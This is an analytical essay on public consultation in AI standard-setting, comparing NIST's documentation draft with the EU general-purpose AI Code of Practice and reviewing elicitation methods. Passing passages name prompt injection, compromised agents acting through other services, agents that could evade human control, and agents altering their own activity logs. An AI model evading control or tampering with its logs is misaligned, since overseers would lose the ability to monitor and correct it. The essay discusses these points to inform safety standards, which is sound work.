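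ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", in official communications and non-statutory documents. Amironesei and Dunietz wrote their draft to match international conventions and took definitions from an ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology. Whoever revises it may face an awkward choice between the required term and the international terminology.

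If NIST completes the draft, INCITS/AI has to propose it to SC 42, and SC 42 has to accept it as a project. National bodies can then change any of it. In the 2025 outlines, NIST said it would have no more influence at that point than a typical contributor. By July 2026 it expected to "contribute heavily", though still as one of many contributors. People who commented on the zero draft are not assured any say at this stage, and they may need to join a national committee to defend the changes they won.

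### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Office had much less freedom over the subject of its code, because the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, had already set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. They would have to document their models, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", would also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. People consulted on the code could not usefully argue for regulating something else. The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began.

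On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act took effect, the Office opened a public consultation and invited people to take part in drafting the Code. The consultation covered transparency and copyright, the identification and reduction of systemic risks, and the later review of the Code. The Office extended the deadline by eight days, to 18 September, and received almost 430 submissions. The public had 50 days to respond, the longest period at any stage, but most of it fell in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday.

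No draft existed, and the Office had published no view on what would count as, for example, an adequate evaluation of a model. But it had already announced four working groups whose subjects closely matched the consultation's questions. Respondents could influence what went into each group's part of the Code, including its methods, but they had little chance of adding a fifth part or otherwise changing which problems the Code addressed. This was about as much influence as the law allowed.

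The participants, nearly 1,000 of them, met online for the first time on 30 September 2024. They included model providers (the companies that make general-purpose models), businesses that build products on those models, academics, civil society groups and organisations representing authors and publishers. This full assembly was called the plenary, and it divided into the four groups:

1. transparency and copyright
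2. identifying and assessing systemic risks
3. reducing systemic risks
4. risk management and governance inside companies

The Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair the groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on reducing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Participants commented on it but didn't vote, so the chairs didn't need to reach consensus, which an ISO committee must do.

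The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, eight weeks after the consultation closed, and took comments for two weeks. They left many details blank and attached open questions to the proposed measures, so the draft partly served as a second round of questions. Two weeks is very little time for an organisation that has to consult its own members, such as a federation of consumer groups in a dozen countries that would first have to translate the text.

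The second draft appeared on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025, a period of nearly four weeks that included Christmas and New Year. The third appeared on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March.

The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the duties began to apply. The chairs had published no further draft for comment in the intervening hundred days. The last stage of a negotiation is commonly the least public, and here that meant most participants first saw the finished wording when they could no longer affect it.

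### The dispute over access

Only model providers had a series of separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, called this privileged access. The groups argued that providers could explain their objections to the people writing the Code, while others among the nearly 1,000 participants were largely limited to upvoting questions on an online platform during the larger meetings.

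Upvoting is a poor way to collect evidence. It favours questions that many people already have in mind, so a familiar worry shared by fifty participants will tend to outrank an unusual failure that only one knows about. A large organisation can also ask its allies to vote. Even a popular question doesn't explain the problem behind it, so the chairs could learn that people cared about copyright without learning what had gone wrong for a particular illustrator.

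Those who thought the providers had too little weight could point out that they made up about 4% of the participants, or roughly forty of the nearly 1,000 in the plenary. Yet the Code was meant for providers, and they would have to decide whether to sign it.

When the Commission set up the process, it explained that the workshops were needed because the Code was mainly addressed to providers, so the chairs had to hear from them in each drafting round. Other participants could comment in writing on every draft, and the AI Office promised to share minutes of the workshops with the whole plenary. The Act gives some support to the Commission's approach, since it allows the Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up a code but provides only that civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

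Both criticisms can be accurate, because one concerns the providers' share of seats and the other their contact with the chairs. The plenary didn't vote, so holding 4% of the seats was not the serious handicap it would have been in a voting body. Influence depended on being able to put a detailed case to the chairs and answer their questions, and the providers had much more opportunity to do this than their numbers suggest. Their share was also small mainly because so many other people took part. About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the beginning of August 2025, so the providers' forty places may have been enough for nearly every company with a direct stake.

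The Commission's reply justifies the workshops better than it justifies the lack of anything comparable for other participants. Chairs who have to write a clause on testing need to know what a test costs and whether it works, and they won't learn this from a thousand-person video call. But the same reasoning applies to independent evaluators who have tried to test a model without the developer's help, and to people who have tried to get a company to correct a harmful output. They also have detailed knowledge, and the chairs can't ask follow-up questions about written comments. Minutes help others see what the providers argued, if they are full enough and available while there is still time to respond.

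### The two processes compared

| | NIST documentation draft | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Already decided at the first question | The procedure, a voluntary result and a shortlist of four topics | That there would be a code, the legal duties it would cover, the deadline and the four working groups |
| Still open at the first question | Topic, scope and content | How companies should carry out the duties |
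| Who had which access | Anyone by email; groups with a willing host through listening sessions; federal agencies and consortium members through their own channels | Anyone in the first consultation; registered participants in the plenary and working groups; model providers in separate workshops as well |
| Who decides the wording | NIST staff, then INCITS/AI and SC 42 | Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs |
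| What the body published | An outline with its reasoning marked, then a full draft | Three drafts and the final Code, with workshop minutes promised to the plenary |
| Time to comment on a full draft | About seven weeks | 14, 27 and 19 days |
| Time taken | 16 months from launch to first full draft, with no final version visible by late November 2026 | Just over 11 months from first questions to final Code |

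The five-month gap in the last row understates the EU's lead, because the Code is a finished document that companies have signed, while the NIST draft still has to go through the whole international procedure. However, the AI Office could start from duties that legislators had spent three years negotiating, whereas NIST had to find out what people wanted a standard for.

NIST was more open about the problem and, in its 2025 outline, about its reasons. The EU process had far more participants in one place and more successive versions to compare. The NIST outline was probably the better opportunity for a small organisation with one chance to comment, because NIST stated which questions mattered most and accepted any form of reply, while a laboratory with a policy team could do well in either process.

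### One provision through the drafts

The EU Code's treatment of discrimination shows how hard it is to work out who influenced a text. In the first two drafts, the chairs listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to address, along with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. In the third draft, published in March 2025, they moved it to a separate list of additional risks that companies might consider. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected.

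The final Code names four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of the four, but these companies must also go through a process to identify other systemic risks, in which they have to consider risks to fundamental rights.

The providers may have brought about the change in the third draft. They took part in the workshops, a shorter compulsory list meant less work for them, and the timing is consistent with their influence.

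However, the chairs could also have relied on a legal argument. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate against thousands of people, so discrimination arguably isn't specific to advanced models. But the opposite reading also has support, because the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when describing the risks from general-purpose models. A careful lawyer could have reached either conclusion without talking to anyone at a laboratory.

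The drafts show what changed, between which dates, and that the change suited one group better than another. They don't show whether the chairs acted on a workshop discussion, a written comment, advice from the Commission or their own second thoughts, and several of these may have favoured the same change. Anyone who takes the third draft as proof of corporate influence should, by the same logic, take the partial return of fundamental rights in the final Code as proof that the protests worked. Both may be true, but finding out would require the comments and the chairs' reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

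NIST's outline for its documentation draft called system documentation "a natural future extension". In its comments on that outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology asked the agency to say that documenting whole systems would be a matter for future work. Amironesei and Dunietz put a note to that effect in the draft's clause on scope in July 2026, but since NIST had already expressed the idea in the outline, the note does not show that the Center's request influenced the draft.

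## When to consult

The Center for Democracy & Technology had to argue for documenting whole AI systems after NIST had already written down its reasons for leaving them out. Supporters of early consultation think this usually happens to people who wait for a draft. Their argument has three premises:

1. A draft fixes the framing, meaning which problem the standard addresses and which solutions its authors take seriously.
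2. Comments on a draft mostly change details.
3. Outsiders can influence the framing before a draft exists.

If all three claims are true, a body that wants outside evidence on the framing should ask for it before drafting. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from American rulemaking, where agencies publish enough information for quantitative research.

### Testing the premises

Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski's *Democratizing Rule Development* (2021) explains why American agencies dislike changing a proposal. By the time an agency publishes an economically significant proposal, it has analysed the costs and benefits and obtained White House approval. Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so a big change may mean a second round of comments. Officials may therefore find it easier to keep the text even when they privately agree with a critic.

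Standards committees don't face those courts, but they have a similar incentive. Under ISO's rules, a committee can skip the final vote only if it makes no technical changes after the public enquiry, so a good objection at that stage can delay the standard by several months. The first premise therefore seems sound for both kinds of body.

The second premise has less support. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski report a "widespread perception" that agencies won't make major changes to a published proposal, but that perception could be wrong. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) counted changes in 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution, each for a different industry. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA changed the text in response to 13 of them. But the researchers couldn't reliably tell big changes from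 small ones, and the premise is only about big ones. The EU Code of Practice is a partial counterexample, since the chairs took discrimination off the compulsory list of risks after publishing two drafts.

Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, provides evidence on the third premise. She studied 19 rules from seven US transport agencies. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, so she had a list of people who had commented before any proposal existed. Her team interviewed 133 of them by telephone. Of the 126 who answered a question about private contact with officials, 49 reported some. Yackee checked whether the agency had moved in the direction each person wanted, towards more regulation or less, by the time it published a proposal or dropped the idea. She estimated that people had a 58% chance of getting the direction they wanted without private contact and an 82% chance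 with it.

This evidence supports the premise only loosely. A measure of "more" or "less" regulation can't show whether anyone changed an agency's understanding of the problem. Officials may also have talked most to people they already agreed with, which would produce the same gap even if those people had no influence.

Agencies could make more use of this stage than they do. For the study that ACUS commissioned, Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski surveyed 43 federal agencies and examined 21 of them closely over the following year. Some used requests for information, listening sessions and advisory committees extensively, and officials repeatedly praised requests for information and advance notices. But most of this engagement was unstructured. The average agency probably does less, because the researchers chose the 21 agencies whose survey answers looked promising.

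Agencies rarely ask formal questions early. *Early but Not Often* (2019), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, counted an average of 13 advance notices a year for rules that the executive branch classes as significant. Agencies issue 200 to 300 such rules a year. The Center put the share at under 5%, although its own figures give 4.3% to 6.5%. Including requests for information and similar documents raises the average only to about 14 a year. Yackee's count is higher and covers more kinds of rule. It found that 647 rules began with an advance notice between 1995 and 2006, while agencies completed 6,146 final rules.

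In 2011 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to require advance notices for major rules, but it never became law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center saw strong arguments for using more of these notices, but said researchers still needed to find out who responds, how good the responses are and whether asking early speeds up or slows down rulemaking.

### Industry's head start

Agencies that issue few advance notices may still talk to many people early, nearly all of them from industry. This is a serious objection to early consultation, because moving the important discussion earlier might move it to the stage where ordinary people have the least influence.

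In a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, law students used the index of EPA's file for each of the 90 rules to sort the recorded contacts by date, type and affiliation. EPA had no duty to record contacts before it published a proposal, so the files are incomplete, but they still list an average of 178 such contacts per rule.

| Average per rule | Informal contacts before the proposal | Comments on the proposal |
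|---|---|---|
| Industry | 84 | 35 |
| Public interest groups | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Ratio | 120 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

The researchers describe the early gap as "at least 170 times", and other scholars have repeated that number, but the averages give a gap of 120 times. Besides the informal contacts, EPA's formal requests for information led to 86 written exchanges with industry per rule. Public interest groups pressed EPA about when it would issue the rules but took little part in deciding their content.

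The law required EPA to base limits for existing plants on what the best-performing 12% already achieved, and the companies had the data, so EPA had a particular reason to talk to them. A standards body that wants to know how laboratories test their models is in much the same position.

The mix of groups that contact agencies varies by field. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski cite a study by Kimberly Krawiec (2013) of the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Financial industry groups accounted for about 93% of the contacts with federal agencies that she counted. But in Yackee's study of transport rules, government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made up 39% of those who reported private contact. Businesses made up 31%, and everyone else, including public interest groups, academics and unions, made up another 31%.

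The comparison can't establish that the advance notices caused the better balance in transport, though they could have helped by telling everyone that a rule might be coming. Yackee interviewed only people who had sent in comments, so she would have missed a company that lobbied without leaving a written record, or a bus passenger who never heard about the rule.

### Whether an open invitation helps

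Opening the early stage to everyone might reduce the imbalance, since the EPA figures show that industry's lead was much smaller in the public comment period than in the informal contacts before it. Individuals can also respond in large numbers when a question concerns their daily work. In 2018, a US agency received more than 5,000 comments on an advance notice about limits on truck drivers' working hours.

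The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues for more open questions at this stage because industry already has so much access. It cites a finding that industry had five times as many meetings as public interest groups with the White House office that reviews rules. Closing the early stage to the public wouldn't stop those meetings.

But an open invitation also gives companies a second way to influence officials, and they are better placed to use it. A trade association can send a forty-page answer and then meet the officials about it. In the EPA rules, industry comments tended to increase when public interest comments did. Early contact can also stop a rule. For rules that agencies eventually withdrew, Yackee estimated that private contact raised people's chance of getting the direction they wanted by 41 percentage points, compared with 18 points for rules that agencies finished.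 She had only seven withdrawn rules, so this is suggestive at best. Still, an exploratory consultation has to treat "no standard" as a possible answer, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants that.

An open invitation probably reduces the imbalance a little. It could increase it if the body counted replies as votes, or decided that, because anyone could reply, it no longer needed to look for people it hadn't heard from. The body has to approach people who won't come forward, and it has to log its private meetings at this stage too.

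Staff and students at Cornell University's Regulation Room project summarised proposed rules in plain language, contacted people who rarely take part and moderated online discussions. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski report that truck drivers, small trucking companies and travellers with disabilities gave the agencies useful information. The project worked with published proposals, which are usually long. The same methods might work better earlier, when agencies are asking open questions, because these are shorter.

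### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a well-balanced consultation can come too early for anyone to know the answers. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

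Suppose developers start letting AI agents make purchases. At first nobody can list all the ways this might go wrong. Three years later the list is long, but thousands of shops have built their payment systems around one way of giving an agent permission, and a standard that required a different way would make all of them rebuild those systems.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem, so he recommended choices that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. For a standards body, this means using an early consultation to find out which choices will be hard to reverse, and planning a revision from the start. In the shopping example, it could ask payment companies how long replacing a permission system would take, which they can estimate before anything goes wrong.

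In 2004 James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued for "upstream" public engagement in *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the think tank Demos. They wanted members of the public to discuss a technology while scientists and funders were still deciding what to develop. Britain's 2003 national debate on genetically modified crops came later in the process, when companies had already developed the crops and the government's farm trials were well advanced. People could say whether they wanted those crops, but it was late to ask what problems agricultural research should try to solve.

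Joyce Tait, who studies innovation policy, warned that early consultation could let a small number of engaged people restrict a technology before there was good evidence about its benefits or risks. Many people also knew too little to have a view. In a 2004 survey for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, only 29% of respondents said they had heard of nanotechnology, the main subject of upstream engagement at the time. Organisers had to explain the technology first, and their explanation could easily shape the answers. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science who favoured public engagement, complained that institutions often used it to win trust without opening their own aims to discussion.

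The point about knowledge applies less to AI in late 2026 than it did to nanotechnology in 2004, because many people have used AI systems or had to deal with their mistakes, and can describe what happened without a briefing. The point still applies to questions about systems that don't exist yet. Members of the public can say what matters to them about those systems but can't supply much evidence.

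### How quickly answers go out of date

Early answers can also be out of date by the time a draft appears. NIST took about 16 months from the launch of its zero drafts project to its first full draft. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double four times in 16 months, so if the best models could complete one-hour tasks at the launch, the best models at the time of the draft could complete 16-hour tasks.

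This is a rough illustration, because the measure is narrow. It comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models, and "length" means the time a skilled person would need for the task. METR's main figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time, whereas the Institute's estimate uses an 80% success rate. The tasks mostly involve software, and METR has said that its current tasks can't give reliable results above 16 hours.

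The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. With the seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, task length would increase about fivefold over sixteen months. A model that can do tasks sixteen times as long isn't sixteen times as dangerous, because task length doesn't show how a hospital uses the model or whether anyone checks its work.

Some answers go out of date much faster than others. Suppose a committee asks how capable an agent should be before its developer must test whether it can evade human control, and most respondents suggest the ability to complete eight-hour tasks. If the best agents can complete one-hour tasks at the time, and that length doubles every four months, they will reach the threshold in a year, before a committee working at NIST's pace has published a draft. The threshold might still be right, but respondents chose it when no agent met it, and they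 might answer differently once it applies to real products.

Suppose the committee asks who must be told when an AI system fails. A patient who received the wrong dose and the hospital that bought the system both want to know, whether the model behind the mistake can work alone for one hour or sixteen. The answers should therefore stay useful for years, although new kinds of product may add people to the list.

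The committee can ask the second kind of question at the start and ask about the numbers shortly before it needs them. It can put the numbers in an annex that it can update without reopening the whole standard. NIST's choice of a general framework for testing partly reflects this thinking. But a standard made up only of lasting principles may be too vague to follow, and if the committee doesn't choose the thresholds, each company will choose its own.

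### The cost of late standards in Europe

An early round of consultation takes time, and the European AI standards show how much preparation time companies can lose when standards are late. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to begin in August 2026, so companies would have had about fifteen months to apply them. But the first standard, EN 18286, went to public enquiry six months after the deadline, and the Commission published the standard's reference two months after the duties had been due to begin.

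EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules by sixteen months for those uses and by a year for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. Job applicants and borrowers therefore have to wait longer for the Act's protections. Companies gained time, but those that had prepared for 2026 had already spent money to meet the original deadline.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up delayed standards. They allowed drafts to skip the final vote, and they gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already involved, to finish before the public enquiry. This was a reasonable response to the delays, since a small group can agree on wording much faster than a full committee, but it gave fewer people a say. Participation is one of the easiest things to cut when a project runs late. Early consultation offers some protection against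 this, because the experts already have the evidence from it when the later stages are shortened.

Even if an early round had delayed the European standards further, eight weeks is short compared with the 29 months between the Commission's request and the enquiry on EN 18286. An early round can also save time if it reveals a disagreement before much has been drafted. The meaning of "risk" was at least one possible source of disagreement. ISO's general guidance on risk management defines risk by its effect on objectives, which in practice usually means the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so European drafters couldn't simply adopt the international texts. Asking "risk to whom?" at the outset might have shown how much new work they had to do, but it wouldn't have supplied the experts to do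 it.

### One round, several rounds or a trigger

A body can hold one long round at the start, repeat short rounds while it drafts, or consult when a particular event happens.

| | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One early round | Respondents have time to consult their own members, and the answers can change the scope | Technical answers may be out of date before the draft appears |
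| Repeated short rounds | The body can update its evidence and ask follow-up questions | People without paid policy staff drop out |
| A round triggered by an event | People have fresh, specific experience to report | The latest failure crowds out other problems |

A single early round of consultation is best for questions about the problem and the people it affects. For a formal standard, the standards body should hold this round before members vote on the project's title and scope. The body should be able to say what decision the answers will inform before it starts.

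Short rounds suit thresholds, costs and test methods, as long as the body doesn't repeat everything each time. The EU Code's short rounds were demanding partly because each one covered a complete draft. A round with three questions about numbers is much easier to answer in two weeks. The body can put those questions mainly to people with the relevant technical knowledge, provided it publishes them so that anyone else can reply.

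A series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres set off one such process in car safety. In November 2000, Congress passed a law requiring the US car safety regulator to make manufacturers report early signs of defects. Yackee recounts that car and motorcycle makers lobbied against all or part of the resulting proposal, while others stressed its importance for safety. The regulator issued the final rule in July 2002, about twenty months after the law, which is fast for a contested rule. The crashes had shown fairly clearly what information was missing.

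AI standards bodies could decide in advance what will trigger a round of consultation, such as a serious incident that the current draft wouldn't have required anyone to report. Otherwise, they may consult after the incidents that get the most press coverage and ignore less publicized failures that harmed more people. The company involved will probably say little during lawsuits or investigations, so standards bodies also need to ask customers, outside investigators and other developers who have seen similar faults. Waiting a few weeks lets basic facts emerge, but after several months some witnesses will have changed jobs or forgotten the details.

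## Getting technical knowledge from developers and researchers

A body that wants technical evidence can publish written questions, interview people separately, hold a workshop, send a survey, or ask a panel of experts for repeated anonymous estimates. These methods differ mainly in whether the body can ask follow-up questions and whether respondents hear one another's answers. When a company reports a fault, an interviewer can ask how it was discovered, which is usually impossible with a written submission. In a workshop, one engineer's description of a fault may remind another of a similar one, but both have to speak in front of competitors.

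### Requests for information

After a request for information closes, staff read the replies and, ideally, publish them with a summary. In January 2026, the US centre, then still called CAISI, issued NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It contains 24 main questions on threats, protective measures, ways to assess an agent's security, ways to limit and monitor what it can access, and priorities for research and government. People had 60 days to reply, and CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for anyone short of time.

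The replies included more than 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Some gave specific engineering advice. Cognition, which makes coding agents, recommended isolating agents in virtual machines instead of containers, because containers, a lighter form of separation, share the core of the host's operating system. An association of app developers warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the computing capacity of the largest cloud companies.

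A written request can also draw out general admissions of weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body for the laboratories, calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" in language models. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. An industry body can admit this weakness more easily than a single company can admit that it lost a customer money. CAISI also posted all replies unredacted and told respondents to leave out confidential business information, so it was unlikely to receive details of failures that companies keep secret.

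The people who reply are self-selected, and many have something to sell. Companies tend to notice the problems their products solve. Okta, for example, which manages log-ins and digital identities, asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities", though it may well be right.

The wording of the questions also affects how much can be learned from agreement among respondents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), CAISI's own overview, reported wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that these threats hold back adoption. But CAISI had asked for threats "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", and its background text had already suggested that security problems could hold back adoption. Anyone who thought that agents mostly suffer from ordinary software faults was arguing outside the request's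 stated focus. It is more informative that Anthropic and Microsoft, which are competitors, both wrote that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

A request for information takes little effort to publish, but answering it well can take a company weeks, and staff need time to read the answers.

#### AI 800-2, an early draft

Three weeks after the agent request, CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software gives to a model and scores. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) explains that the draft advises evaluators to state what they want to measure, report how uncertain the results are, and think carefully before giving a model internet access, because it might look up the answers.

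CAISI held this consultation at the draft stage. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices reflected CAISI's experience of testing models with leading American AI organisations, so those organisations' experience had informed the text before outsiders could comment. CAISI asked which practices were missing or wrong, which were established and which were still emerging. The question about established practices suits a technical audience because people can answer it by describing what they do.

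People could email comments in any form until 31 March. CAISI didn't plan to publish them, so outsiders can't easily count or read them. Some respondents posted their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, told CAISI about its researchers' recent findings on the reliability of agents. In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI, published guidance that referred readers to AI 800-2 and linked to the initial draft. Evaluators may therefore start relying on a draft before the comments on it have been addressed.

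The two comment periods overlapped for more than five weeks, even though they relied on largely the same small group of specialists. Researchers at Princeton replied to both, but a small company might have had to choose between them.

### Separate interviews

In a structured interview, the body asks each person the same core questions in the same order, then follows up on whatever is unclear. It sends the topics in advance so that people can check dates and records. One staff member asks the questions, another takes notes, and the interviewee corrects the notes afterwards. The body should ask to interview the person who ran the test as well as the person who handles policy, because the policy person may know only what senior management was told.

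Interviews are the best way to reconstruct a sequence of events. An engineer might mention that a test passed only because a colleague had restarted the model halfway through, a detail that would probably be left out of a formal submission. Interviewing companies separately also makes it harder for them to adjust their answers to match each other's.

Interviews can't show how common a problem is. If ten interviewees have all seen the same fault, that may be why they came to the body's attention. The results also depend on the interviewer, who may show more interest in answers that fit an existing theory. With preparation, notes and corrections, a one-hour interview can easily take a day of staff time, so twenty interviews would take one person about a month.

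### Technical workshops

CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025 on how to monitor AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail for another body to copy most of it.

CAISI staff first read 23 papers and drafted a set of categories for types of monitoring. They then held two small invitation-only workshops, one with 33 federal officials and one with 26 outside experts, and asked each group six open questions. One was what would be useful or critical to track, even if nobody yet knew how. A third workshop brought together 157 people through NIST's AI consortium. In small groups, they wrote down their own categories before seeing CAISI's, then said what CAISI had missed or duplicated. The hosts worked from notes, chat logs and shared documents and made no recordings.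 Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme.

Asking people for their own categories first was a good idea, because experts who have seen an official list tend to suggest small changes to it.

The discussions also revealed confusion that a questionnaire might have hidden. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another asked how monitoring differs from an audit. In a survey, both might have ticked a box saying that their organisation monitors its systems continuously.

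It is harder to tell who attended. Rao and colleagues report "over 250" participants in total, but their figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They list model developers among the attendees, yet their breakdown of roles at the large workshop gives numbers for academics, evaluators, deployers and computing providers but not developers. Without recordings, nobody can check a quotation. ACUS advises agencies to consider recording meetings and publishing the result, which is sensible for most public meetings but would probably make an engineer less willing to describe a failure.

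Large workshops leave little time for each person. More than 400 people joined a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST's published agenda filled most of the day with talks and a panel, and allowed one hour for four breakout sessions. If participants had divided evenly among the sessions and shared the time equally, each would have had about 36 seconds to speak.

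Participants still made useful points, noting that disconnecting one computer may not stop a compromised agent because the agent can act through other services. NIST now plans to revise its incident-response guidance and convene a group on monitoring and containing agents, although MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* found no deadlines in the plan. A body seeking new evidence would do better to hold several meetings of about twenty people, even though each needs a host, a note-taker and someone to sort the notes.

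### Surveys

A survey can estimate how common something is. The body decides whose experience it wants to measure, gets or makes a list of those people, tries the questions on a few of them, and sends everyone the same form. It then sends reminders and reports how many people it asked and how many replied.

A standards body might survey 200 people who test AI models and get 60 replies. If 45 of those who reply say they have seen a model pass a safety test and later fail in the way the test was meant to detect, that is 75% of the replies. But the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 22.5%, if none of the other 140 had seen such a failure, to 92.5%, if all of them had. A short follow-up with some of the people who didn't reply would narrow this range.

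Nobody has a complete list of people who test AI models, and many of them work for the same few laboratories. Fifty survey replies from one company may all describe the same testing system. An anonymous survey may let employees answer more frankly, but the body then can't ask follow-up questions or easily check that a respondent is genuine. Surveys also miss whatever their designers didn't think to ask, so they are more useful after interviews or a workshop than before.

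### The Delphi method

Sometimes a committee needs a number that nobody has measured. The Delphi method collects estimates from experts without letting seniority or a loud voice settle the matter:

1. The organiser defines the quantity precisely and chooses a panel.
2. Each expert privately gives an estimate and a reason.
3. The organiser sends everyone the estimates and reasons without names.
4. Each expert revises the estimate or keeps it, again with a reason.
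5. The organiser stops after a set number of rounds and publishes the median, the spread and the reasons of those who still disagree.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. At first their highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. The estimates were never tested against a real attack, so we don't know whether they became more accurate.

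An invented example with a less alarming subject shows the difficulty. Seven experts estimate what percentage of serious faults a particular safety test misses:

| Expert | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 8% | 12% |
| C | 10% | 15% |
| D | 15% | 18% |
| E | 20% | 20% |
| F | 40% | 25% |
| G | 60% | 55% |
| **Median** | **15%** | **18%** |
| **Spread (second-lowest to second-highest)** | **8% to 40%** | **12% to 25%** |

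A, B, C and D based their first estimates on the same published trial, in which the test caught nearly everything. G had seen faults that appeared only after an agent had worked for several hours, but the test stops after twenty minutes. When the organiser circulated the reasons, A to D raised their estimates a little. F lowered theirs by 15 points, mainly because most of the other estimates were lower.

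The spread has shrunk from 32 points to 13, so the panel seems much surer of its answer. Suppose a team then plants 200 realistic faults in a model and the test misses 72 of them, or 36%. The median has moved only 3 points closer to that figure, and the revised spread no longer includes it. F, who began closest to 36%, abandoned a good estimate.

The experts' agreement was weak evidence because four of them had relied on one trial and F had followed the majority. In a real panel, people who disagree may also get tired and drop out, which narrows the spread of estimates without changing anyone's mind. But G's reason was valuable because it showed that the committee should find out what happens when the test runs for longer. If the committee has the resources to plant 200 faults, it should do that instead of asking for estimates. If it doesn't, it can use a Delphi panel, which takes little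 of each expert's time but usually several weeks overall, because the organiser has to wait for everyone in each round.

### Questions that draw out evidence

CAISI encouraged people to send concrete examples and case studies, but many of its questions invited lists of recommendations. For instance, it asked which controls "could ensure or improve" the security of agents. It also asked how threats, risks or vulnerabilities vary with a model's capability, its surrounding software, its tools, the way a company deploys it, where it runs, what people use it for, "and otherwise". An engineer who had dealt with one bad incident might not know where to begin with a question that broad, though a researcher could answer it at length.

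CAISI also asked about the use of "rollbacks", meaning ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions. A body that wanted evidence on this could break the subject into smaller questions:

> Describe the last time you had to undo something an AI agent had done. What had it changed, and how did anyone notice? How long did the repair take, and what couldn't you restore? Do you test whether you can undo an agent's actions? How many tests have you run, how many failed, and how much staff time, computing and delay does each one involve? What result, or what change in the agent, would make you stop relying on that test? What, if anything, should a standard require?

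The question about the preferred rule comes last, as question 5, because people who have already recommended a rule are likely to pick examples that support it. Since they describe what happened first, the committee can check whether their rule would have helped. It is also evidence if someone says they have never had to undo anything.

The number of tests matters as much as the number of failures, since three failures in 40 tests call for a very different response from three in 4,000. It also helps to separate computing expenses from delays, because a laboratory may hardly notice a computing bill that a small developer can't pay, while a two-week delay might bother the laboratory more.

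In question 4, the committee asks respondents what would change their answers. A developer might say that it relies on the test only while agents can't alter their own activity logs. The committee can write that condition into the standard and ask again if it stops holding. If a respondent can't think of any result that would change their answer, the answer is probably a company position, and the committee should give it less weight as evidence.

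### The American rule on identical questions

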